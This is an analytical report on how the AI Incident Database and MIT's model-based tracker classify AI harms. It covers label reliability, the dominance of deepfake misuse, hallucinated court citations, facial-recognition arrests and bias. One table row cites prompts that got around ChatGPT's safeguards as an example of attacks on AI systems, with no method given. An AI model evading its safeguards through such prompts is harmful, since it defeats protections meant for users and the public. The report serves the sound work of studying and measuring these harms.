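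Separating the calls should make an article's indignant tone less likely to raise the rating. It also makes the second call depend on the first, so if the model misses a financial loss when summarising the incident, it can't rate that loss later.

The software stores a short justification for every decision and a rating of how confident the model is, so that people can trace mistakes. Automation also lets Mylius apply a new taxonomy to old incidents without anyone having to reread them. The tracker has already done this. It began with 10 categories of harm, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The company Arcola AI built and runs the current software.

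### How reliable the labels are

In April 2025, Mylius reported that spot checks suggested about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's rating. Two points is half the range of the tracker's current five-level scale. A few ratings were further off, in some cases because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. Mylius advised readers to treat the patterns in the data as illustrative.

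The 20 percent figure concerns severity and does not show how often the model chose the wrong domain, which matters more for claims about the most common types of harm.

By November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative was reporting that the classifier agreed with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agreed with each other. It described the supporting article as "forthcoming". Its overview page for the tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, still stated that nobody had completed a systematic validation study.

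The published evidence comes from a pilot reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same 10 incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of labels. The researchers compared these labels with those from eight language models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

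The reviewers did not agree very well with each other. On severity, they scored 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and researchers usually describe 0.31 as "fair". On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, the reviewers scored 0.56, or "moderate". A model can therefore match human experts on severity and still be unreliable at judging how bad a particular incident was.

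Most models assigned domains about as well as the reviewers, and every model assigned causal labels better than they did. That is encouraging, but the sample had only 10 incidents, so one changed answer moves the domain score by 10 percentage points. The sample also included at least one incident from every domain, so rare types were overrepresented.

The comparison favours the models in one respect. The researchers scored them against labels that two people had discussed, but scored the reviewers against each other's initial labels. Discussion should remove some careless mistakes, so a model as good as one reviewer would probably score higher than the reviewers did.

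The models did worst on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight scored below chance. The researchers then used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies. Its improvement on subdomains may be noise, because it had been only slightly below the human level there and the new instructions did not cover them. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to develop them. They planned a larger study that would set some incidents aside for checking.

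Across three runs on each incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. This consistency makes the totals more stable, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

High agreement between people has a similar limit. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of AI failures, the author and an engineer at Meta separately labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. Two incidents involved made-up legal advice or citations, and could have been labelled by mechanism, as hallucination, or by consequence, as legal liability. Both annotators followed the convention of labelling by consequence, but another pair could have agreed just as fully on hallucination.

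### How the scheme changes the totals

The tracker gives each incident exactly one domain. In the version that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used, the seven domain totals add up to 1,498, the number of incidents. The domains' shares therefore add up to 100 percent, but the Air Canada case counts only as misinformation and not also as a system failure.

Schemes that allow several labels avoid this choice, but their shares no longer add up to 100 percent. In the GMF pilot, incidents had an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each, so the shares of incidents with each cause would add up to 378 percent. A pie chart of such labels would be misleading, because each slice would show a share of the labels, not the incidents. The tracker's harm categories also overlap. Its lowest severity level, "Negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of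 that type, so a researcher has to exclude that level before counting how many incidents caused a harm such as financial loss.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested a compromise in which the model would score how relevant each of the seven domains is, instead of assigning only one. The Air Canada case could score highly for both misinformation and system failure. Researchers would still have to decide how high a domain's score must be for a case to count under it.

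The same labels can produce different rankings at different levels of detail. In the version with 988 incidents, malicious actors and misuse was the largest domain, with 283 incidents, ahead of system failures, with 261. But the largest subdomain was lack of capability or robustness, a kind of system failure, with 253. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation came second, with 193. System failure led at the subdomain level because misuse was spread across more subdomains.

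Moving the boundary between two domains can have the same effect. If the classifier had treated all misinformation in that version as system failure, the combined domain would have had 370 incidents and overtaken misuse. In the later version, which has 1,498 incidents, the same change would give the combined domain 510, still fewer than the 567 for misuse. Misuse therefore leads in the newer data however the classifier handles cases like Air Canada's, although other boundaries could still matter.

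Labels can also change after publication. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database's MIT page showed 270 system failures. The later version showed 261, although the counts for the four other domains listed in the earlier copy had all grown. Either the classifier moved some incidents to other domains or editors removed them. More changes are likely, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole collection with a newer model and revised instructions. Comparing each domain's share of incidents at two dates is reliable only if the same model and taxonomy produced both sets of labels.

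Researchers with a narrow question can avoid fixed types. Mengesha and colleagues recommend first specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which harmful event to count and over what period. For the Air Canada case, the question might be how many customers who ask an airline's chatbot about refunds lose money each year because of a wrong answer. The count would include Moffatt whether a database had filed his case under misinformation, system failure or financial loss.

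## Which types of harm are most common in the AI Incident Database?

Deliberate misuse is the most common type of harm in the AIID by a wide margin. The latest full set of figures comes from an MIT tracker export dated 10 June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* gives these totals, from which the shares follow:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
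|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 37.9% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21.0% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16.2% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13.1% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 2.8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 1.6% |

In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still ranked misuse first and system failures second.

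Misuse would still lead even if the classifier had mislabelled many incidents. For system failures to come first in the June export, the classifier must have mislabelled at least 127 of them as misuse, even if it made no mistakes in the other direction. That is more than one in five of the misuse incidents.

### What the misuse consists of

MIT divides misuse into three subdomains: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Most misuse incidents fall in the third. In an earlier, undated snapshot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* put 329 of 426 misuse incidents, or 77 percent, in that subdomain.

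Cyberattacks are rare by comparison. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, also undated, finds very few among the misuse incidents of the three preceding years. In the older version of the data on the AI Incident Database's own page, which covers 988 incidents, subtracting fraud and disinformation from the misuse incidents leaves only six for cyberattacks and weapons combined. The number has probably risen since. Atherton assigned five of the 109 incident IDs added between February and April 2026 to a cybersecurity group, and 11 of the 148 from May to July to a group that covers both cybersecurity and AI agents.

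The 77 percent overstates the share of scams, because the fraud subdomain also includes plagiarism and sexual images. Atherton groups incidents by hand and separates them. Across the two batches, 49 of the 257 new incident IDs, or about a fifth, were scams, 41 were political misinformation or influence operations, and 23 were synthetic sexual images.

In many of these scams, according to Atherton, a fake video shows a familiar politician, presenter or business leader endorsing an investment or a product. The scammers spread the video on a large social network, often through paid advertisements, and lead anyone who responds towards a money transfer. Scammers imitated Elon Musk in five of the entries added between November 2025 and January 2026. In others, they imitated people known mainly in one country, such as Greece's finance minister or a Thai news presenter.

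Making deepfake video is the most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

About half of all incidents were intentional in MIT's broad sense, which does not require malice, and only 2 percent arose before deployment. The share of incidents with a human cause is a poor measure of how often people misuse AI, because the classifier does not always attribute intentional harm to a person. In the version with 988 incidents, it labeled 416 as intentional but only 281 as caused mainly by a human, so it attributed at least 135 intentional incidents to the AI system or "other".

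### Three misuse entries

Incident 1824 concerns a romance scam in Taiwan. A September 2026 news agency story on the AI Incident Database's front page reports that prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people. They allege that the group used voice cloning to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million), an average of roughly $1,400 each. The story describes a business run by a married couple, with separate teams for finding targets, handling new customers, public relations and returning customers. The team that found targets began creating profiles on dating apps in 2022.

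Much of this work needed no AI. The voice software presumably made the invented partners more convincing, but the story's opening does not show how many victims would have paid without it.

Incident 1819 is smaller and more typical. Someone took real footage of a Slovenian surgeon, Erik Brecelj, and altered the sound and content so that he appeared to recommend Detoxil Water, a supposed cure for parasites. The source is a warning from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia, which says that unknown advertisers have misused his identity before. The warning links to the video on Facebook and lists the authorities that the chamber notified, but it does not mention a buyer, a sum of money or the tool that altered the video.

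Incident 597 is a different kind of case in the fraud subdomain. In October 2023, someone created and shared fake nude images of girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* page lists the app Clothoff as one of the systems allegedly involved. The incident has 57 reports, partly because one of the girls, Francesca Mani, and her mother began campaigning for stronger laws after the school's response.

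Entries like the Slovenian one help to explain why some fraud incidents appear to have low severity ratings for direct financial harm. For each type of harm, the tracker separately rates harm directly associated with the incident, secondary harm, and harm that the model infers from the description. In the June 2026 export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had the lowest positive rating for direct financial harm. At most 332 could have had a higher one, and these would include losses from causes other than fraud. If the fraud subdomain still made up 77 percent of misuse, it would have contained about 440 incidents, so at least 100 or so of them could not have had a higher rating.

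Sexual images and plagiarism account for some of the difference, since they do not always cost anyone money. A public warning about a fake advertisement can also be recorded as an incident before anyone identifies a victim. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* scores how far the ratings for each type of harm lean towards severe. Financial harm ranks fourth of ten on the direct ratings and first on the inferred ones, so the classifier seems to infer serious losses more often than the reports document them.

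### How the mix has changed since 2022

Other types of harm were once more common than misuse. In a TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used the tracker's labels to compare recent incidents with older ones. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most frequent systems in the incidents. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than those three combined. Incidents involving malicious actors have increased eightfold since 2022, the largest rise in any domain.

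The available snapshots show the same change in the cumulative totals:

| Snapshot | Total incidents | Misuse | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID page, undated, probably first half of 2025 | 988 | 29% | 26% |
| MIT overview, undated, probably autumn 2025 | About 1,200 | 35% | 22% |
| MIT export, 10 June 2026 | 1,498 | 38% | 21% |

The dates of the first two are estimates based on their size. In the second, 426 misuse incidents make up 35 percent of the total, so the total is about 1,200. Atherton's numbering had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a total of 1,366 incidents for the tracker in March 2026.

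These totals change slowly because they include every incident since the database began, so the incidents of a single year show recent changes more clearly. In the second snapshot, misuse made up 35 percent of all incidents but 57 percent of those from 2025. Similarly, between the first and third snapshots, the collection grew by 510 incidents and misuse grew by 284, or 56 percent of the increase. System failures grew by 53 and discrimination and toxicity by only 24. Relabelling could explain some of this, but probably not most of it.

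If misuse made up 57 percent of the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, about 156 incidents involved other types of harm, more than the AIID's total for any year before 2022. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different versions of the data. Booth found that incidents of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents in the human-computer interaction domain rose. These include cases in which people developed delusions while using chatbots.

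The change also affects what share of incidents count as serious risks under the EU AI Act. In the second snapshot, the classifier rated 35 percent of incidents as "high risk". By November 2026 this had fallen to 26 percent, although the prohibited category had grown from 3 to 5 percent. One likely reason for the fall is that the Act's high-risk category mainly covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and fake investment advertisements do not fit it well. The models in MIT's pilot were least reliable on these labels, so part of the fall may be due to classification error.

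### Why recorded misuse has grown

The most obvious explanation for the rise in deepfake incidents is that the tools have become better and cheaper. Booth notes that the rise coincided with rapid improvements in the quality and availability of deepfakes. Atherton argues that a fake only has to be plausible for long enough to make someone act. Scammers can produce many versions at little cost, see which ones attract clicks and adjust the rest.

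Some evidence from outside the incident databases supports this. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. The foundation assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its count depends partly on how hard its analysts search, but more searching alone is unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase in one year. The paper also describes a wave of deepfakes that affected more than 500 South Korean schools in August 2024. Over 80 percent of the identified suspects were minors, which suggests that the tools required little money or skill.

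The outside evidence about scams is less conclusive. *The Deepfakes We Missed* uses FBI complaints that mention synthetic media, not dollar losses, because it is hard to tell which losses deepfakes caused. Its findings are meant to show only the direction and approximate size of the harms.

Wider use could produce the same rise even if the tools had not become more dangerous. If twice as many people make synthetic videos and the same fraction are scammers, the number of scams doubles. Researchers would need to know how many synthetic videos people make to separate the two explanations, but nobody counts them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used a stand-in for this count in a study of 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID, dated between March 2017 and September 2025. Programmers give stars on GitHub to software projects they like, and the paper estimated use from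 the number of stars for eight deepfake projects, giving older stars less weight.

GitHub stars are a weak substitute for a count of users, because they exclude scammers who pay for a commercial voice-cloning service and include programmers who may never make a deepfake. The AIID's figures therefore can't show whether a typical user of these tools has become more likely to harm someone. This matters little for deciding how much help victims need, but it matters more for judging whether the tools' safeguards are working.

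Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. But greater interest in AI generally would also increase reports of faulty cars and biased software. Press interest could explain why misuse grew faster than everything else only if journalists had become especially interested in deepfakes and scams.

The increase in malicious use may be real. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, the AIM and AIAAIC, and found a similar increase from the early 2020s. It argues that highly visible or alarming harms are especially likely to become public, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot is easier to miss. All three collections rely heavily on the media, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real increase than the foundation's count of videos.

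Press coverage does not follow the size of the loss either. The AI Incident Database has 30 reports on incident 634, in which scammers reportedly used a deepfake of a finance chief to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. It has only six on incident 147, a reported $35 million fraud that used a cloned voice. The Westfield case has more reports than both combined. Coverage may even fall as a type of scam becomes more common, since the hundredth fake endorsement is less newsworthy than the first. If so, the database could be missing a growing share of ordinary scams.

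The last explanation is that the AIID's contributors look for misuse. After his wider searches in south-eastern Europe, Atherton read about manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through local coverage. At least 14 of the 25 political IDs added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Without them, the political group would be smaller than the group for robots and self-driving vehicles.

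Such searches can change a quarter's figures, but they are less likely to account for the long-term trend. About two dozen Kosovo and Balkan cases were identified in the two batches, while misuse incidents rose by 284 between the first and third snapshots. Entries normally carry the date of the harm, so adding an old scam from 2023 or 2024 raises that year's total and makes the later increase look smaller. A bias towards misuse could still affect every year, especially if editors often rely on fact-checking sites, which specialise in false images and videos.

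Another news-based collection suggests that fraud's lead over other misuse depends partly on who collects the incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) sorts a large set of AI incidents from the news into similar subdomains. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18.16 percent of the set, and fraud, scams and manipulation make up 11.75 percent. In the AIID version with 988 incidents, the fraud subdomain was about 32 times as large as the one for cyberattacks and weapons. The two collections differ in period and method, but differences in actual misuse alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

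Misuse has probably grown, and cheaper tools and wider use are probably the main causes. The eightfold figure is a poor estimate of how much it has grown. Mengesha and colleagues point out that any raw count depends on how often people report a harm, how much they use the technology and how often that use causes harm. Changes in reporting could have exaggerated the growth or hidden some of it.

### Incidents with no known developer

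According to Booth, more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unidentified AI developer. Much of this is due to the rise of misuse. Unlike most self-driving cars that crash, a deepfake advertisement doesn't carry its maker's name, and the people who made it have good reason to hide.

Social networks make the source harder to trace. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta, which owns both, but do not say which tools the scammers used. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) similarly notes that anonymous accounts can share a deepfake without declaring where it came from. It found that 9.4 percent of incidents had neither a known developer nor a known deployer, the person or organisation that used the system. Deepfakes accounted for 80 percent of these incidents. The 9.4 percent figure is much lower than Booth's because it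 also covers earlier years and counts only incidents in which both parties are unknown.

The AIID's editors fill the gap with general labels. One is "unknown generative AI tools", whose page includes incident 1288, a fake investment scheme that used the likeness of Guernsey's chief minister. The Westfield case appears under "deepfake technology developers", even though its description names a specific app.

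It is also unclear whether the scammers in some entries used AI at all. Many titles refer to a "purported deepfake" because the editors have only a victim's account or a police warning. People could mistake an ordinary video edit for AI, particularly now that they expect AI to be used. In most other domains, the reader at least knows which product was involved.

Missing developer names distort any ranking of companies by number of incidents. Booth found that the major AI companies appear most often, which is unsurprising given how many people use their products. But if a third of recent incidents have no known developer, a company whose tools are popular with scammers could have almost no incidents listed under its name, while a company with a well-known chatbot will be listed for many of its public failures.

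Platforms can be easier to identify, but their role in the harm is hard to count. Reuters reported that Meta had projected that 10 percent of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". The AIID covers Meta's alleged role in a single entry about its automated advertising systems, incident 1268. Separate entries cover individual scams on Facebook.

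Labels on AI-generated material could eventually identify more of the tools. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the voice company ElevenLabs support Content Credentials, a system that labels such material with watermarks and metadata. ElevenLabs also offers a tool that checks whether its own technology produced a recording. However, the image generator Midjourney did not support Content Credentials as of January 2026, and scammers can choose tools that don't label their output.

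## How much of the record is error, hallucination and bias?

About half of the incidents in the AIID's June 2026 export (753 of 1,498) fall into the three MIT domains closest to error, hallucination and bias: system failures, misinformation, and discrimination and toxicity. The match is loose because hallucinations can fall into at least two of these domains, and much of the discrimination and toxicity domain concerns toxic content, which need not involve bias.

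### System errors

Almost every incident in the system-failure domain belongs to one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", which had 253 of the domain's 261 incidents in the older version of the data on the AI Incident Database's MIT page. The label would cover both a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and a moderation system that bans thousands of innocent users, so engineers can learn little from it about what to repair.

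According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, this subdomain's share of incidents fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of system failures still rose, but misuse grew much faster, so the smaller share does not show that AI products have become more reliable.

### Where the fault lies

A system failure is not always a fault in the model. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 AIID incidents for CSET and found six ways in which AI leads to harm. The first three in this table are intentional and the others are not:

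| Mechanism | Meaning | Example from the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system built for something else | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does or stops it working | Prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
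| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or produces biased output | Wrong home-care hours in Arkansas |
| Failure of human oversight | People working with the system fail to catch its mistakes | Cancelled visas in the UK |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of the setting in which an organisation uses it | Unpredictable shifts at Starbucks |

The Arkansas case was a model error. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities should receive, based on their answers to a health questionnaire. Many people lost a large part of their care although their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced the state and the software's vendor to inspect the algorithm, and they found that it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly. It had produced wrong results for more than 19 percent of the people in the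 programme. People had complained before the lawsuit, but neither the state nor the vendor had found the error.

In the British case, people were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. ETS, a testing organisation, used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS could declare a result invalid, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and classed all the others as questionable. The government then cancelled thousands of visas. The software was clearly flawed, and anyone who saw the 97 percent figure should have suspected it. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software too much, starting from its verdict and seldom moving far from it.

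Starbucks' scheduling software did what the company wanted. It predicted how busy each store would be and scheduled staff accordingly, which saved money. But workers often learned their shifts at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely, so they could not plan their income or their lives outside work. To solve this problem, the company would have had to give more weight to stable hours, since a more accurate forecast would not have been enough.

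These mechanisms often overlap. Hoffmann uses crashes involving driver assistance to illustrate both AI failure and failed oversight, because the car makes a mistake and the driver does not correct it in time. But the driver may not have had a fair chance to react, since the US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the car handed back control less than one second before impact. "Failure of human oversight" therefore describes how the harm happened and does not assign blame.

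MIT's taxonomy has no subdomain for failed oversight. The visa case could count as a system failure or as overreliance on AI, which is in the human-computer interaction domain. The Starbucks case fits best under declining job quality, in the socioeconomic domain. Someone who looked only at system failures could miss both cases.

The choice of scheme also affects whether misuse or failure appears more common. Hoffmann applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 AIID incidents and linked 89, or 45 percent, to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. In MIT's data from about the same time, system failures made up only 22 percent. Much of the difference arises because Hoffmann's category includes biased output and false information, which MIT puts in separate domains. She also allowed an incident to have several mechanisms.

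With a sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be from 38 to 51 percent. The combined share of MIT's three domains falls within that range, so the two sources' results are more consistent than their headline figures make them look. Misuse ranks first in MIT's data partly because MIT splits unintended failures among several domains.

### Where hallucinations go

MIT's figures don't show what share of incidents involve hallucinations. A chatbot's false statement can count as misinformation or as a system failure, as the Air Canada case showed, and the classifier has to assign it to one category. Other hallucinations could fall under privacy or discrimination if those harms are more prominent in the reports.

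The misinformation domain also includes incidents that aren't hallucinations. In the older version of the data, 105 of its 109 incidents belonged to subdomain 3.1, which includes systems that spread false information without inventing it. For example, Hoffmann describes an audit of Amazon's search engine, which ranked products containing vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. People, not the software, had written the false claims. The domain's total of 196 incidents in June 2026 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of hallucination incidents.

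The trend is also unclear. Booth found a fall for 2025, but the number of incidents in the domain grew by 80 percent between the first and last snapshots, while the whole collection grew by 52 percent. Editors may have added many such incidents in 2026, including some from earlier years, or the classifier may have relabelled older ones.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are the best place to count hallucinations, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up every cited case. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because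 they had defended the citations instead of correcting them.

In CSET's terms, this was an AI failure followed by a failure of human oversight. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) attributes similar cases to both malfunction and "misuse" by lawyers and litigants. Most of these people were careless and did not intend to deceive anyone. A researcher who counted every case the OECD describes as misuse would group these careless errors with deliberate fraud.

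The AI Incident Database's *Judicial integrity* page lists 35 incidents in which court papers or rulings contained apparently false citations, quotations or sources. It omits two others, so the total is at least 37. One is the Avianca case (incident 541), which has 58 reports according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 3045*. The other is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 709*, in which a person in Manchester who had no lawyer relied on ChatGPT.

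Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a specialised register, gives a very different picture. It tracks court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though he makes a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The register had 486 cases in October 2025 (Cronkite News, 2025) and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

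That is about 63 times the number of AIID entries, or somewhat less if the AIID has relevant entries that its page on judicial integrity omits. The AIID also sometimes counts two cases as one incident. It has one entry for two US judges whose separate rulings contained AI errors, and another for two extradition appeals in England. Such combined entries are far too few to explain the gap.

The main reason is that Charlotin looks for one kind of event that leaves a public record. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Even so, he told Robert that his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. A national register can find cases in a country the AIID barely covers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK, whereas only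 three of the AIID's 37 entries are clearly British.

The register also differs from the AIID in who appears to be responsible. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the register's cases involve people representing themselves. When Cronkite News examined the US cases in October 2025, 189 of the 324 involved such people and 128 involved lawyers. In the AIID, only about four of the 35 incidents on the judicial integrity page are identifiable as cases of self-representation. Most concern lawyers, and some of the firms or clients are famous. The entry on lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, has 26 reports. A bad brief filed by an unknown person in a divorce is less likely to make the news.

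If the AIID had a separate entry for every case in the register, invented court material alone would make up about 60 percent of the database, and misuse would no longer rank first. That would not show that hallucinations are the most common AI harm, because the ranking depends heavily on which harms someone has made the effort to count. An equally thorough register of deepfake scams would also add a great many cases.

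### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

The two sources also suggest different trends. Robert reports that the register's quarterly count fell during 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Cases in the register |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, up to 23 November | 117 |

The last figure covers less than two months, and some recent decisions have probably not reached Charlotin yet. But the decline was already visible in the first three quarters. By contrast, the AIID's editors created 25 of the 35 incident IDs on its judicial integrity page after January 2026. Several of those entries concern events from 2025, so they partly reflect when the editors found the cases. Someone who saw only the new entries could easily conclude that the problem was getting worse.

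Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues punished. Judges may also comment less often on a mistake they have seen many times, and the register omits false citations that no judge discusses.

The remaining errors could also be harder to notice, because a simple search exposes a made-up case, while a reader has to open the decision to catch a false quotation from a real one. Products sold specifically to lawyers have not prevented either kind of error. The AIID has entries on false quotations reportedly generated by Westlaw CoCounsel and on a fictitious citation in a brief prepared with Harvey's legal AI platform. In another incident, listed on the AIID's *AI-assisted legal research systems* page, a lawyer admitted using a legal tool called Irys without checking some of the citations.

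Robert reports that Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem, since he thinks there are not many cases "all things considered". He may well be right about the frequency, given how many filings courts handle. In many cases the court catches the error and fines whoever made it, but the harm is more serious when false material reaches a ruling. An Indian company tribunal reportedly relied on hallucinated precedents, and an Oklahoma judge reportedly used fictitious citations in a family-law order.

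### What the discrimination domain contains

The discrimination and toxicity domain has three subdomains, two of which cover bias in the usual sense. One is unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, which covers unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race or gender. The other is unequal performance across groups, such as a speech recognition system that makes more mistakes with some accents. The third subdomain is exposure to toxic content, including hate speech, violence, child sexual abuse material and harmful advice.

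In the older data, unfair discrimination accounted for 115 of the domain's 219 incidents, or 53 percent. At the same share, it would account for about 128 incidents in June 2026, less than 9 percent of the AIID. The actual figure may be lower, because MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that unfair discrimination's share of the domain has fallen since 2020 while toxic content's has risen. Counting unequal performance as bias would add some incidents, but the domain's 16 percent share of the AIID clearly overstates the share of bias.

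Race is the most common basis for unequal treatment in CSET's annotations. *CSET Charts*, a test version of the AIID's page for these annotations, lists race in 43 incidents, sex in 21, national origin or immigration status in 12, and disability, religion, and sexual orientation or gender identity in 11 each. An incident can have more than one basis. These figures are a rough guide at best, because CSET did not choose its first set of incidents at random.

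### A wrongful arrest and a benefits cut

Incident 1416 shows how hard it can be to recognise bias in a single case. In July 2025, Angela Lipps of Tennessee was arrested over a fraud in North Dakota, more than a thousand kilometres away. Police in Fargo had reportedly relied on a facial recognition match. She spent nearly six months in jail before her lawyer produced records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes her lawsuit, in which she alleges that the police had no other evidence and treated the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

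The software apparently made a mistake, and the police failed to check it. Nothing in the AIID's summary suggests that Lipps's race, sex or age contributed to the false match. Her case would be evidence of bias only if the software made such mistakes more often for people like her, which a single arrest cannot establish. Hoffmann counts at least 11 wrongful arrests of this kind in the AIID and classes them all as AI failures, a category that covers both ordinary errors and bias.

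The Arkansas home-care algorithm raises a similar problem. It treated people with certain conditions worse than others who needed as much care, so the case arguably belongs under unequal performance across groups, but it was also a programming error. The classifier would have to assign it to one domain, so either the count of errors or the count of bias would omit it.

Bias is usually easier to establish by comparing many decisions. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its analysis covered more than 18,000 people and found that the algorithm wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. No defendant could have discovered this from their own score. Many cases of bias will therefore stay out of a news-based database until a journalist, researcher or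 court obtains the data.

### Has bias become rarer?

Booth found a drop in discrimination incidents for 2025, and the discrimination domain grew slowly between the snapshots. Both are consistent with a real fall in bias. Developers have had years to respond to cases such as COMPAS, and some police departments now have rules against relying on facial recognition alone.

Rules limiting police use of facial recognition have not always prevented arrests after false matches. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, allows officers to use a facial match as a lead but not to establish identity. But Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested there in 2024 for cheque fraud after a false match, and he alleges that a detective failed to investigate properly. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not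 been at the bank. The judge allowed his lawsuit to continue and ruled that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Police in Florida also arrested Richard Dillon after a facial match, although he told them in 2023 that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. CBS News reported in June 2026 that his was one of more than a dozen such arrests in recent years (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) mainly criticizes police for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of investigating further.

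These arrests show that the recent figures are incomplete, though they do not prove that bias is as common as before, since any of them could be an ordinary error. Dillon sued about three years after his arrest, and the ruling in Osorio's case came two years after his. The AIID normally dates an incident by when the harm occurred, so lawsuits filed in 2027 or 2028 could still add incidents to 2025. A deepfake scam can become public within days, so the yearly total for such scams is complete much sooner.

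Press interest has probably shifted as well. Hoffmann warns that the AIID overrepresents harms connected with current public debates, and that misuse of generative AI has driven much of the recent debate. Coverage of individual arrests is uneven. The AIID has eight reports on Lipps's case but only one on the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police reportedly detained after another false match.

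Unfair discrimination's share of the domain could have fallen even if the number of cases did not, because chatbots and image generators gave people new ways to produce or encounter toxic content. This does not explain the drop in 2025, but delayed reports and reduced press interest could.

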